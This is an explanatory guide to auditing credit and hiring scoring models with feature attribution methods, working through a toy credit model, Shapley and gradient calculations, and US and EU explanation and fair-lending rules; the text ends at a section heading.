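# Using feature attribution to audit credit, hiring and other high-stakes scoring models

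## Scoring models, decision rules and feature attributions

A scoring model turns a person's record into a number, which an organisation uses to accept, reject or rank that person, or to set the price they are offered. Banks score loan applicants this way, and some employers score job applicants. Feature attribution methods divide a score among the model's inputs, such as card balance and late payments. Auditors, lenders and regulators use them to investigate why an applicant was refused, whether an input carries information about race or sex, and which reasons to give in a rejection letter. Interpreting an attribution properly requires knowing how the model produces the score and how the organisation uses it.

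### Scorecards

The simplest scoring model is a table of points. To build one, modellers take a sample of past accounts, some good and some bad, and look for the entries in a credit file or application form that best separate the two groups. Each possible entry is worth a number of points, and the applicant's points add up to the score. This method is described in the FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of a manual for US bank examiners whose text dates from 2007. A typical model keeps only eight to fifteen of the candidate inputs, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). The usual ones are payment history, the share of available credit in use, the length and mix of the credit history, and recent applications for new credit, according to the *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026), which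 the nonprofit research group FinRegLab wrote with a working group of banks.

Commercial scorecards are mostly confidential, but the Federal Reserve built its own from the credit records of about 200,000 people and published every point. It made three cards: one for people with at most two accounts (a "thin" file), one for people with three or more accounts and no serious blemish (a "clean" file), and one for people with a serious blemish. These rows come from the first two cards.

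| Entry in the credit record | Points, clean file | Points, thin file |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of revolving credit in use | 0 | 0 |
| 95% of revolving credit in use | −172 | −152 |
| No credit inquiries | 0 | 0 |
| Three credit inquiries | −14 | −48 |
| Latest late payment this month | 0 | 0 |
| Latest late payment a year ago | 389 | 179 |

Higher scores are better. The Federal Reserve explains that a score of 1,000 means the person is certain to perform well on their accounts over the next 18 months, so ten points equal one percentage point of probability. Someone with a clean file who uses 95% of their credit instead of 5% loses 172 points, whatever else is in the file. Because the table is the whole rule, anyone who has it can work out the score, see how many points each entry took away, and say what a different entry would have earned. The effect of an input can still depend on the rest of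 the record, since three inquiries take away 14 points on one card and 48 on the other, but only through the choice of card, which is visible.

The Federal Reserve's staff added up probabilities directly to reduce computation. Industry models more often add up log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), where p is the probability of default. A sum of log-odds can take any value and still give a probability between zero and one. However, equal steps in log-odds are unequal steps in probability. Going from −3 to −2 raises the probability of default from about 5% to 12%, while going from 0 to 1 raises it from 50% to about 73%.

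Few lenders show log-odds to anyone. They rescale them into numbers that are easier to read, often by choosing how many points should double the odds. MathWorks' documentation for the scorecard function *formatpoints* includes this option. Whether a higher number means more or less risk is also a convention. FICO scores, which commonly run from 300 to 850 in the US, rise as risk falls, whereas the log-odds of default rise with risk.

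### From score to decision

Someone has to set a cutoff to turn a score into a decision. The FDIC describes this choice as a balance between approvals and losses, because a looser cutoff brings in more revenue but also more bad loans. In FinRegLab's example, a lender approves everyone at 700 or above, rejects everyone below 600 and sends the rest for further review. Some lenders use two scores, each with its own cutoff, and look more closely at applicants who pass one and fail the other.

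A lender may also apply rules outside the model, such as requiring a minimum income or letting a loan officer overrule the score. The European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) summarises workshops with 13 banks, which reported that their credit models mostly support human decisions, although small retail loans are sometimes approved automatically. The decision rule consists of the model, its cutoff and the policy rules around it. An auditor who looks only at the model can miss the reason for a refusal. For example, if an applicant with an excellent score is refused for failing the income rule, no breakdown of the score will show the cause.

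Most scores rank people by risk but don't give a probability of default. The lender needs a separate step, calibration, to attach a default rate to each score. The FDIC warns that the same bureau score can correspond to different default rates at different banks, even where it ranks borrowers correctly.

### Boosted trees and neural networks

A scorecard is easy to read because each input adds to the score separately. Newer models don't keep the inputs separate in this way. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions (is card use above 80%? are there more than two inquiries?) that ends in a number. A boosted-tree model adds up the numbers from many small trees, often hundreds, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. A neural network computes weighted sums of the inputs, applies a nonlinear function to each sum, and repeats the process on the results in each subsequent layer.

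Credit auditors are most likely to encounter tree-based models. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports from the same 13-bank workshops that banks use these models for both credit scoring and fraud detection, and neural networks mainly for fraud detection. But lenders have many options. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) compares 33 methods for predicting default, from logistic regression through boosted trees to transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. The more complex models attract lenders because they can capture nonlinear relationships and effects that depend on context. FinRegLab's earlier simulations put the gain in approvals at up to 4%.

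The drawback is that nobody can write the rule down as a usable table. A scorecard with ten inputs and ten ranges for each has 100 entries. If every input can change the effect of every other, the table needs an entry for each of the ten billion combinations. The lender can still run the model on any record, but it has no short description of what the model will do across all of them.

Lenders may not always need to accept this trade-off. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) used loans from Lending Club, a US peer-to-peer lender, to compare a boosted-tree benchmark with two kinds of model that people can read directly. The readable models performed comparably with ten inputs, 88.5% fewer than the benchmark. This is only one dataset, but it gives auditors a reason to ask why a lender uses an opaque model before they try to explain it. Opinions differ on what explaining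 an opaque model involves. Most of the banks in the workshops told the ECB that they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions, but they had no shared understanding of the word "explainability". Some could name the risk drivers behind an output but couldn't describe the process that led to it.

### The example model

A made-up credit model, small enough to check by hand, has the features that make real ones hard to read. Its score is the log-odds of default:

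f = −3 + 1.5u + 0.5·min(d, 2) + 0.5·u²·q

Here u is the share of the card limit in use, from 0 to 1, d is the number of late payments, and q is the number of recent credit inquiries. The lender declines an application when f is above −1, which corresponds to a default probability of about 27%.

The first two terms could come from a scorecard, with everyone starting at −3 and a card at its limit adding 1.5. Each of the first two late payments adds 0.5, and any more add nothing. In the last term, the effect of an inquiry depends on the card balance. An inquiry adds 0.5 when the card is at its limit, 0.125 when the balance is half the limit, and nothing when the balance is zero.

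The example applicant has a full card, four late payments and three inquiries. Their score is −3 + 1.5 + 1 + 1.5 = 1, which gives a default probability of about 73%, and the lender declines. An applicant with zeros for all three features scores −3, which gives a default probability of about 5%.

| Record | u | d | q | Score f | Default probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 5% | approve |
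| Inquiries only | 0 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 5% | approve |
| Full card only | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 18% | approve |
| Full card and inquiries | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 50% | decline |
| Example applicant | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 73% | decline |

The same three inquiries don't change the score in the second row but change it by 1.5 in the fourth, which turns an approval into a refusal. So no single number describes how much inquiries count in this model, even though its formula fits on one line.

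### What an attribution is

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines a feature attribution as a decomposition of a single prediction into one contribution per input. Most attribution methods divide up the difference between the applicant's score and the score of a reference record, called the baseline. The baseline can be a record of zeros, the average applicant, or a sample of past applicants.

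The example applicant scores 1 and the clean-record baseline scores −3, a difference of 4. Late payments account for 1 of this difference, and card use by itself accounts for 1.5. The remaining 1.5 appears only when card use and inquiries occur together, and the formula doesn't determine how to divide it between them. Attribution methods divide such joint effects differently, so two correctly computed attributions for the same applicant can disagree.

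An attribution also gives a person much less information than a readable model. According to *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a person can work out the output for a given input from a readable model, but not from a list of attributions. Suppose the applicant has four late payments and learns that they contributed 1 to the score. Having two instead would not change the score, because the effect stops growing at two. The attribution doesn't show this, so the applicant might naturally expect the contribution to halve.

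The attributions so far are local because they concern one applicant. A global attribution describes the model's behaviour over many people, and is commonly calculated by averaging the absolute values of the local attributions. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) ranks inputs this way. Averaging can hide how much an input matters for one person. Imagine ten applicants with three inquiries each, nine of whom owe nothing on their cards while the other has used their full credit limit. Measured from the clean record, inquiries contribute zero for the nine. The global figure for inquiries is therefore a tenth of the remaining applicant's, and a bank that relied on the global ranking could tell that person that inquiries hardly matter.

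### Four meanings of "drives the score"

People who ask what drives a score can mean four different things, and the answers can differ even for the same applicant and the same small model.

Changing one entry, holding the others fixed and running the model again shows how the function responds to that entry. For the example applicant, removing every late payment lowers the score to 0 and removing every inquiry lowers it to −0.5, but the lender still declines in both cases. Cutting card use to 40% lowers the score to −1.16, and the lender approves. The model uses the entry in the file even if it is wrong. The FDIC notes that when a bank fails to report a card's limit, a scoring model may substitute the highest balance the customer ever ran up. Someone who owes $3,000 on a $10,000 limit, and has never owed more, would then appear to have used the full limit. If that person has four late payments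 and three inquiries, the example model gives a score of 1 instead of about −1.4, and the lender declines someone it would have approved.

A rejected applicant may instead want to know what separates them from someone who got the loan. The answer depends on which approved applicant they are compared with. An approved applicant who also has a full card, but no late payments or inquiries, scores −1.5. The gap is now 2.5, with late payments contributing 1 and inquiries 1.5. Card use contributes nothing because it is the same for both applicants, even though it is the only one of the three inputs that could have reversed the decision by itself.

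Risk managers often call an input important when it predicts default in the population, which is a fact about borrowers and may have little to do with a particular formula. People with no savings may default more often and may also run their cards up to the limit. Savings would then predict default, but the example model has no term for savings, so correcting the applicant's savings would leave the score at 1. The Federal Reserve also points out that an input that predicts strongly on its own can add little once a model has the others, and that a weak one can become important when combined with other inputs.

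Some attribution methods follow the model's formula more closely, and others depend more on patterns in the population. Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds on a logistic regression fitted to Lending Club loans. The first gave credit only to inputs that the model used, while the second spread credit over correlated inputs. The researchers ranked each applicant's inputs by attribution and then set them to the average, one after another. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the first method's ranking, which is good evidence for staying close to the formula when an applicant wants to know what to change. The second method did better in an experiment on gene data, where the aim was to learn about the world rather than about a model.

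Finally, someone may be asking what causes default. Credit inquiries show how different this question can be from those above. An inquiry does not make anybody poorer, and deleting the example applicant's three inquiries would lower the score from 1 to −0.5 without changing the applicant's ability to repay. An inquiry can come from a person comparing car loans or from a person whose money has run out, and the Federal Reserve's report treats the first as much less of a warning than the second. Model builders try to allow for this by counting similar inquiries within about two weeks as one. An attribution cannot distinguish these cases because it describes how the formula uses the count, not why the inquiries were made. More generally, Sarpong and Commey point out that attributions are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and real data satisfy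 even more rarely.

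## Setting up the audit

Before computing attributions, an auditor has to decide what question the audit should answer, find out which laws apply, get access to the right model and choose which of its outputs to explain. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice later, because attribution software returns equally tidy numbers for the wrong model or question.

### The question

Audits of scoring models usually address one of four questions. An applicant, or the team handling their complaint, may want the reasons for a single refusal.

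A regulator or civil rights group may want to know whether the model uses a protected trait such as race or sex, directly or through a proxy. One person's attributions can't settle this, so the auditor needs the records of many applicants and some information about the trait itself. US lenders often lack that information because federal rules generally bar them from asking about race or sex outside mortgage lending. Inputs that look ordinary can be proxies. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can serve this role, according to the PYMNTS news report *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026).

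Some audits examine a single input that seems unsound. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the main US consumer credit rules, gives an example in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023). In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had limited customers' credit lines because they shopped at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. To investigate such an input, an auditor follows it across many applicants, checks whether the data are accurate, and measures how much the score changes when the input changes.

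In a general validation, the lender wants to know whether the model behaves sensibly across the applicants it is likely to score, and doesn't suspect a particular problem. Global attributions help, but they can't replace tests of accuracy and calibration.

An answer to one of these questions can be useless for another. For example, a global ranking of features by importance may reassure the validation team, but it can't explain why a particular applicant was refused.

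### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, require a US creditor that refuses credit to tell the applicant why. This adverse action notice must state the principal reasons specifically, so a creditor can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. The duty also covers existing accounts, for example when a creditor closes one customer's card.

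Under the official commentary to Regulation B, the reasons a creditor gives for refusing an applicant, including any drawn from attributions, must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored, even if the applicant won't see how a factor relates to creditworthiness. The commentary doesn't prescribe one method for choosing the principal reasons, but it describes groups of other applicants with whom the creditor can compare the person it refused. It also suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

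The commentary also says that if an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses them, the reasons must come from the loan officer's review. If a fixed rule triggers an automatic refusal, the creditor must name the factor in that rule. In both cases, even a correctly computed attribution of the score would give the wrong reasons.

The wording of each reason has to be specific too. Regulation B's sample form includes the reason "insufficient credit references", but a creditor that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references" instead. In the example model, "credit history" would be a poor reason because it could mean late payments or inquiries. An auditor who groups related inputs to get steadier numbers still has to work out which input belongs in the notice.

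The CFPB published three circulars on how these duties apply to complex models, but withdrew them on 12 May 2025, among 67 guidance documents. Circular 2022-03 confirmed that creditors must give specific reasons even when they use algorithms they don't fully understand. Circular 2023-03 warned creditors against ticking the nearest reason on the sample form, and Circular 2024-06 covered background reports and algorithmic scores about workers.

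The withdrawal left Regulation B and its commentary in force. The CFPB said in the 2023 circular that such circulars were general statements of policy and imposed no legal requirements on creditors, and most of that circular's guidance came straight from the regulation. The withdrawal mainly removed the agency's opinion on harder cases. For example, the CFPB thought that a lender whose model rejected an applicant because of their profession would probably break the rules by giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason. That reasoning fits the text of the commentary, and an auditor may still find it persuasive, but can no longer present it as current guidance.

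A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), applies when a decision relies on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's file. A lender that used a credit score must disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, in order of their effect. The lender can normally list no more than four factors, but may add a fifth if the number of inquiries was a key factor. This list is close to a ranked attribution, but it doesn't satisfy ECOA because it explains the credit score rather than the lender's decision. The FCRA also covers employers, landlords and insurers who act on consumer reports.

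### Protected traits

Until 21 July 2026, Regulation B recognised claims of disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking policy falls more heavily on a protected group without a sufficient business reason. A CFPB final rule that took effect that day removed these claims. The regulation still prohibits treating people differently because of a protected trait. According to *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, the regulation also prohibits neutral criteria that stand in for a protected trait if the creditor designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis.

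Before the change, attributions and further tests showing that a model relied heavily on postcode, and that postcode closely tracked race, were a good start for a disparate impact claim under ECOA. Under the new rule, the auditor also needs evidence of intent, which attributions can't provide. It would have to come from development records showing, for example, who proposed the input, what they knew about it and which alternatives they rejected.

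Disparate impact remains part of other laws. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court held that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, home equity loans and other credit secured on homes. The Department of Housing and Urban Development has proposed repealing its own disparate-impact regulation, but this can't overturn the court's decision. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog that supports the CFPB's new rule, expects the rule to matter most for credit cards, personal loans and car loans. Even there, state law may apply. New Jersey has adopted regulations that recognise disparate impact in lending, housing and employment, and the blog names Massachusetts, California, New York and Illinois as other states where regulators may pursue such cases.

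In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. The CFPB's rule has no effect on it.

### Rights to an explanation in the EU

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the EU clarified what this means for credit scoring.

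A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that seemed to suggest she was creditworthy. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have produced the same values.

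On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

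For the example applicant, such an explanation might state that the lender would have approved the application if the applicant had been using 40% of the card limit and everything else had been the same. An attribution doesn't contain this information, so the auditor has to get it by running the model on changed records. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) also uses credit scoring as its test case, and argues that methods for generating explanations are inadequate by themselves and that courts should interpret "explanation" broadly.

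A company can't avoid the duty simply by calling its model a trade secret. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. A credit bureau may also have to explain a score rather than leave that to the lender. In a 2023 case about the German bureau SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

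These GDPR rights cover only fully automated decisions, but the banks in the ECB's workshops mostly used credit models to support human decisions. Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies whether or not a human made the final choice. It gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the role that a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants.

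Article 86 has applied since August 2026, but people may not be able to use it against a lender until December 2027. A widely used online copy of the act, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, gives the start date as 2 August 2026, when most of the act began to apply. But an amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules that classify AI systems as high-risk, which now apply to credit and hiring systems from 2 December 2027. The amendment didn't postpone Article 86 itself, but according to a 2025 working document of the Council of the EU, no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise concludes that the practical reach of the right follows the later date.

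Even then, the act will generally cover a system already on the market or in use only if its design changes significantly after that date. A bank that introduces a scoring model in mid-2027 and then leaves it unchanged may therefore owe no explanation under Article 86, though it would still have duties under the GDPR. The EU's revised consumer credit directive also gives borrowers a right to an explanation when a lender assesses them by automated processing, and national rules must apply from 20 November 2026.

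The 2026 amendment makes it easier to audit AI systems for bias. Subject to safeguards, it allows companies that supply or use these systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that the new provision for systems outside the high-risk category does not require companies to look for bias.

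### Hiring tools in New York City and Colorado

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may use a covered automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Employers must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

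The required audit compares outcomes across groups. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, or how often it scores them above the median, and divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. The law doesn't require anyone to compute feature attributions or tell rejected candidates why the tool scored them poorly. An employer can therefore comply without knowing what drives the scores, and even good attributions would not satisfy the audit requirement.

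Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, is broader and covers lending as well as employment. As passed, it requires those who use high-risk systems to assess the systems' impact, notify the people affected and give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, including how the system contributed to it. People can also correct wrong data and appeal the decision. Lawmakers postponed the start from 1 February to 30 June 2026 and kept debating a narrower replacement, so an auditor should confirm which text applies to the employer, and from what date, before treating any of these duties as current.

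### Model risk guidance for US banks

US bank supervisors also issue guidance on checking models. The current version is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, issued jointly with the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026, SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, which many older audit manuals cite. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models.

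The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it isn't binding. Supervisors won't criticise a bank simply for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance covers boosted trees and other conventional AI models, but not generative or agentic AI.

Feature attribution is a small part of this guidance. The guidance mentions interpretability measures and comparisons with other models as alternatives for validators who find it impractical to evaluate the theory behind a model's design. Validators also compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes and continue to monitor the model after the bank starts using it.

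The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method and excludes fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. An auditor who used this definition to set the scope could miss a minimum-income requirement, which would usually fall outside it but still belongs in the audit as part of the decision rule.

### Access to the model

An auditor's access to the model limits which attribution methods they can use. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients, which measure how quickly the score changes as each input changes, between the baseline and the applicant. It works only if the model has useful gradients and the auditor's software can read them. Neural networks generally have useful gradients, but boosted trees don't, because their scores stay flat between split thresholds and jump when an input crosses one. Fast Shapley methods for trees use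 those thresholds and the values at the trees' leaves directly, so the auditor needs the model file.

Other Shapley methods need only query access to the model. The auditor submits records that mix the applicant's entries with entries from the baseline, and receives the scores. With one baseline record, three inputs give eight combinations and ten give 1,024. Thirty give more than a billion, so the auditor has to test a sample of the combinations. The result will be less precise if the lender limits the number of queries.

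The form of the answers also matters, because rounding can hide a feature's effect. Suppose the example lender shows the auditor scores rounded to the nearest whole number. For someone with half their card limit in use and no late payments, one inquiry moves the score from −2.25 to −2.125. The auditor sees −2 both times and could conclude that the inquiry has no effect.

An auditor who sees only decisions has even less information. If the auditor removes only the example applicant's late payments, or only the inquiries, the lender still refuses, so both could look irrelevant. But removing both lowers the score to −1.5, and the lender approves. Without scores, the auditor has to test combinations to find out that they matter.

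Auditors need more than the model to answer some questions. To test for proxies, they need data on protected traits or a way to estimate them. To find out whether the same training process would produce a model with different attributions, they need the training data and code. Outside vendors may refuse to share these. The Federal Reserve's guidance acknowledges this problem but still advises banks to understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance. A bank should ask for audit access before it signs the contract, when it has the most leverage.

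### The version that made the decision

An audit copy can differ from the system that processed the application if the lender has since retrained the model, moved the cutoff or changed how it fills in missing data. The auditor should obtain the version in use on the day of the decision, including the code that prepares the inputs, and run the applicant's record through it. For the example applicant, the score should be 1. If the lender's log shows a different number, the auditor needs to find out why before computing any attributions.

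Policy rules deserve the same attention. Suppose the example lender also refused everyone with more than three late payments. The example applicant, who has four, would still score 1, and late payments would still contribute 1 relative to a clean record. But reducing card use to 40% would no longer get the applicant approved. Under Regulation B's commentary, the lender would have to name the late payments that triggered the rule, even though card use has a larger effect on the score.

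If loan officers override the model to approve some applicants above the cutoff, and do so more often for men than for women, the lender treats the sexes differently, but the difference doesn't appear in the model. The auditor can detect this only by comparing scores with the final decisions in the lender's log, preferably along with the officers' stated reasons.

Developers can also build models to make their explanations look harmless, so an auditor should test important findings against the deployed system's behaviour.

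### The output to explain

An auditor could explain at least three outputs of a scoring system: the log-odds of default, the probability of default and the decision. Rescaling log-odds into points makes little difference. If 20 points double the odds, one unit of log-odds is about 29 points. Each contribution becomes about 29 times as large and may change sign, but the order of the inputs by size of contribution stays the same.

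The same change in log-odds can change the probability by different amounts, depending on the starting score. In the example model, two or more late payments always add 1 to the log-odds. This raises the probability by about 7 percentage points for someone with an otherwise clean record, and by about 23 percentage points for someone who also has a full card and three inquiries. If the lender would lose all of a $10,000 loan on default, the late payments would add about $720 to the expected loss in the first case and $2,310 in the second.

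The choice can change the order of the reasons. The table shows the example applicant's Shapley values. Each value is an entry's average effect over every order in which the clean record's entries can be replaced with the applicant's. The bottom row codes the decision as 0 for an approval and 1 for a refusal.

| Output | Card use | Late payments | Inquiries | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 2.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.00 |
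| Default probability, in percentage points | 36.7 | 14.5 | 17.1 | 68.4 |
| Decision | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

*Rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.*

Card use ranks first in every row. Late payments rank second when the output is log-odds, inquiries rank second when it is probability, and the two tie when it is the decision. The model, applicant and baseline are the same throughout. Inquiries rank higher in the probability row because they have an effect only when the applicant also has a card balance. The balance has already raised the score to a steeper part of the curve, where each unit of log-odds adds more to the probability. The average for late payments includes some effects measured near the clean record, where the curve is flatter.

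If a model has only three inputs, the lender could list all of them in the notice, and their order might not matter much. But if it has thirty, the choice of which output to explain could determine which four reasons an applicant receives. Regulation B doesn't specify which output to use, so the lender should choose one in advance and apply it to everyone.

Log-odds are a sensible main choice for the example lender because the model adds up its terms on this scale and the lender compares the result directly with the cutoff. Late payments also contribute the same amount whatever the other entries are, which makes errors easier to find. Probability is more useful when the lender sets prices according to expected losses. The decision itself is better as a check on the main result, even when the audit is about a refusal, because it discards a lot of information. Scores of 1 and −0.9 both become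 refusals, although the second applicant is much closer to approval. Integrated Gradients also can't explain the decision, because the decision's gradient is zero everywhere except at the cutoff, where it doesn't exist.

### A specification for the example lender

The auditor should write these choices down before computing anything, to avoid the temptation to try several outputs and baselines and keep the most convenient result. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a document to accompany explanations of individual decisions and suggests that it could help companies meet the AI Act's transparency requirements. An audit specification can be shorter. This one assumes that the example lender makes unsecured personal loans in the US and has no policy rules apart from its cutoff.

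| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the adverse action notice give the principal reasons for refusing the example applicant? |
| Legal standard | ECOA and Regulation B, including the official commentary, as in force on the date of refusal. Check any FCRA disclosures separately. |
| Decision rule | The model version in use on that date, with a refusal when f is above −1. Use the decision log to confirm that no policy rule or override affected the result. |
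| Record | u = 1, d = 4, q = 3. Compare these entries with the credit file, then confirm that the deployed model returns f = 1. |
| Access | The full formula, the code that prepares the inputs, unlimited queries and the decision log. |
| Output | Log-odds. Repeat the analysis for the decision and report any change in the order of reasons. |
| Baseline | The clean record, with a second analysis using approved applicants. |
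| Method | Exact Shapley values, with Integrated Gradients as a check on the log-odds result. |
| Behaviour test | Change each reported entry, alone and together with the others, and run the deployed model again. |
| Grounds for rejecting the notice | It names an entry that had no effect on the score, omits the entry with the largest contribution, or uses wording that could refer to more than one input. |
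| Outside the audit | Whether the model disadvantages a protected group, and whether any input causes default. |

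## Computing attributions with gradients and Shapley values

Attribution methods compute their numbers in two main ways. Some use the model's gradient. Others replace some of the applicant's entries, run the model again and compare the scores. The example model is small enough to do both by hand. The calculations below use log-odds and compare the example applicant (u = 1, d = 4, q = 3), who scores 1, with the clean record of zeros, which scores −3. The difference to explain is therefore 4.

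### The gradient

The gradient has one number for each input, called a partial derivative. This number is the rate at which the score changes when only that input changes.

| Input | Partial derivative | Value for the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Card use, u | 1.5 + u·q | 4.5 |
| Late payments, d | 0.5 below two late payments, 0 above | 0 |
| Inquiries, q | 0.5·u² | 0.5 |

Neural network software calculates all the partial derivatives in one backward pass through the network, so a gradient takes little more computation than a score. An auditor with only query access can estimate the derivatives by changing one input at a time slightly and running the model again, which takes one extra query per input.

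The gradient is accurate for small changes. If the applicant cut card use from 100% to 90%, the gradient predicts that the score would fall by 0.45, and it would actually fall by 0.435. The gradient of zero for late payments is also correct for a small change, because an applicant with three late payments gets the same score as an applicant with four. But it doesn't measure the total effect of late payments, which raised this applicant's score by 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes the same problem using a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, even though the input accounts for the whole rise.

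Gradients also depend on the units of the inputs. If the lender recorded card use as a percentage from 0 to 100, its partial derivative would be 0.045 instead of 4.5. Inquiries would then rank first, although applicants' scores would not change.

### Gradient times input

Multiplying each partial derivative by the applicant's entry removes the effect of units. For the example applicant, this gives 4.5 × 1 = 4.5 for card use, 0 × 4 = 0 for late payments and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for inquiries. These add up to 6, but the gap is 4.

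Two errors produce this total. The method attributes 0 to late payments, although they added 1. It also attributes 4.5 to card use and inquiries (3 and 1.5 respectively), although together they added only 1.5 through the term 0.5·u²·q. This second error occurs because the method uses only the gradient at the applicant's record, where the term is much steeper than its average between the baseline and the applicant.

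The method also depends on which value of an input is recorded as 0. Suppose the lender recorded the share of credit still available, 1 − u, instead of the share in use. The applicant's entry would be 0, so its attribution would be 0, and the explanation would omit the largest contribution to the score.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to avoid these problems. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the applicant, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two entries:

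IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the applicant's record, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the applicant. In the example, the record at each point on the line is u = α, d = 4α, q = 3α.

- For card use, the partial derivative is 1.5 + 3α². Its average is 2.5, and the entry differs from the baseline by 1, so the attribution is 2.5.
- For late payments, the partial derivative is 0.5 on the first half of the line, where there are fewer than two, and 0 on the second half. The average of 0.25 times 4 gives 1.
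- For inquiries, the partial derivative is 0.5α². The average of 1/6 times 3 gives 0.5.

The attributions add up to 4, which matches the gap, a property called completeness. Late payments now get their full attribution because the line passes through the region below the cap. If the lender recorded available credit instead, card use would still get 2.5, as long as the auditor converted the baseline the same way.

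Some points on the line are impossible records, such as one with 2.4 late payments, and the result depends on how the model behaves at those points.

### Baseline Shapley

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. To apply them to a model, an auditor has to decide what it means for an input to be absent. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares several answers and proposes Baseline Shapley, in which an absent input takes its value from the baseline record. With three inputs, the auditor has to score eight combinations of present and absent inputs.

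| Entries taken from the applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −3 |
| Card use | −1.5 |
| Late payments | −2 |
| Inquiries | −3 |
| Card use and late payments | −0.5 |
| Card use and inquiries | 0 |
| Late payments and inquiries | −2 |
| All three | 1 |

The auditor starts from the baseline, switches the entries to the applicant's values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the score. An input's Shapley value is the average of its changes over the six possible orders. Card use adds 1.5 in the three orders where it comes before inquiries and 3 in the three where it comes after them, so it gets 2.25. Inquiries add 1.5 if card use has already changed and nothing otherwise, so they get 0.75. Late payments add 1 in every order, so they get 1, and the three values again add up to 4.

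The general formula groups together the orders that lead to the same comparison:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. Here n is the total number of inputs, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

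Baseline Shapley works with any model, but the number of input combinations to evaluate doubles with each extra input. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 inputs, which requires roughly a million combinations per applicant.

### Dividing the joint effect

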